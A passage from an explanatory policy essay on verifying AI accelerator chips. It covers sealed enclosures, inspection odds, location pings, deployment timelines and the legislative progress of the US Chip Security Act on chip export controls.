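
of finding at least one. Suppose the owner has altered 500 of 10,000 accelerators, so f is 5 percent. If she always recognizes tampering, 60 checks give her a 95 percent chance of catching him. If she misses half of the altered chips, she needs about 120 checks. But if the owner has altered only ten of the 10,000, 60 perfect checks will find one only 6 percent of the time.

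Random inspection is good at detecting an owner who has unlocked thousands of chips to train a large model, but it would probably miss one who has opened a single chip to extract a secret. He could also report that chip as lost. This is a good reason to give every chip its own keys.

### Objections to sealed accelerators

The inspector has to choose the chips herself and arrive at short notice, so the owner has to let her into buildings that hold commercial or military secrets. A government may suspect that she is a spy, and if its engineers helped design the enclosure, other countries may suspect them of planting a weakness in it. Ansari cites a proposed framework for auditing AI whose highest level includes surprise visits and destructive tests on sample hardware. The proposal describes that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

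The seals may not be reliable either. Petrie and Aarne report that people can apparently defeat some of the seals used during the Cold War. But they think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's accelerators without being noticed, especially with cameras running.

False alarms are much more expensive with tamper-responsive enclosures than with tamper-evident ones. If 0.1% of 100,000 tamper-evident enclosures falsely indicate tampering each year, inspectors have 100 extra cases to investigate. If those enclosures destroy their contents instead, the owner loses 100 working accelerators, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. The owner may also worry that an enemy could trigger the mechanism deliberately.

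Accelerators also break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. A technician who opens an enclosure for a repair could tamper with it, or could break the seal for an innocent reason.

Repairs are a bigger problem for larger enclosures. Suppose 1 percent of accelerators need a hands-on repair each year. An enclosure around a single accelerator then has a 1 percent chance of needing to be opened that year, but an enclosure around a rack of 72 has a chance of 1 − 0.99^72, or about half. The maker could put spare accelerators inside so that the enclosure can stay shut after a few failures. This is harder with Google's chips, which are connected in a grid, because one failed chip disrupts the routes between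 the others.

Cooling is a problem because an Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger one that contains the cooler needs openings for air or liquid, which an attacker could also use. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing the air through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside.

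Much of this is still untested. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, but they leave attack tests of the enclosure, processor and rule checks to future work. Ansari cites an assessment that rated on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because there were no functional prototypes. Time to compromise can't be measured until a design has a working version, so neither proposal can yet be compared with the consoles on equal terms.

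### How soon protected chips could matter

Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to develop and replace unprotected chips in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer began work in December 2026, the replacement would occur between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 5.5 to 8 years, including 4 for sufficiently wide deployment. Both estimates depend on the manufacturer's cooperation.

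Adding protection to existing accelerators would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think outside engineers could have a basic tamper-evident enclosure ready to deploy within one to three years. The complete system might take two to four years if it is easy to integrate, and the whole program would cost $10 million to $100 million. But equipment added later is easier for an owner to disconnect, and a firmware update can be no more secure than the chip it runs on. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. Many of those data centers will now open with unprotected hardware.

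### Location checks

The measures closest to deployment would report where a chip is without controlling what it does. A server in a known place would send the chip a message, or ping, and time the reply. For example, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be in China or on a congested network in Singapore. A chip in a warehouse, or one its owner keeps offline, doesn't reply at all. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests using pings to detect anomalies, then following up with a video or on-site inspection. It warns that an owner could stage a video inspection or fake one with AI.

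GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Such a demonstration shows that the timing works, but not that the chip can keep its signing key from a smuggler.

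*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It judges that location checks would help enforce export controls by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost," but warns that they have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It prefers a centralized ping system, supplemented by physical inspections, to video checks, inventory software or asking owners to mail in chips. In a separate cost comparison, CSET found pings more cost-effective than inspections and suggested adding only a small number of visits.

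CSET would have an independent organization run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET would also make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Regulators would let companies choose their own methods for a trial period, then decide whether to require a particular one.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of tampering or diversion. The bill is mostly about producing evidence. It does not require kill switches or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area), according to a clause quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting the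 bill.

Besides pings, the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories," as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic visits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The worry is fair, given how the smuggler in Malaysia fooled inspectors.

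That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law. A year is far too short to develop new integrated hardware, so the first measures would have to be inspections, or software or firmware on chips not designed to resist their owners.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In November MIT Technology Review quoted Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, as saying that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives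 put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral source, but his account fits what Nvidia already sells. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country they are in. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The industry's objection therefore looks weak if "infeasible" means that the chips can't report a location, but stronger if it means that nobody has shown the reports would stay accurate when the owner wants to falsify them.

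In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip export measures to the annual defense bill, and China's government denounced the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Chip Security Act was among the bills under consideration. Support grew in November after a spy scandal, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to attach three export-control bills. His was the last approval needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. The wording will determine whether exporters must use pings or can comply through scheduled visits.
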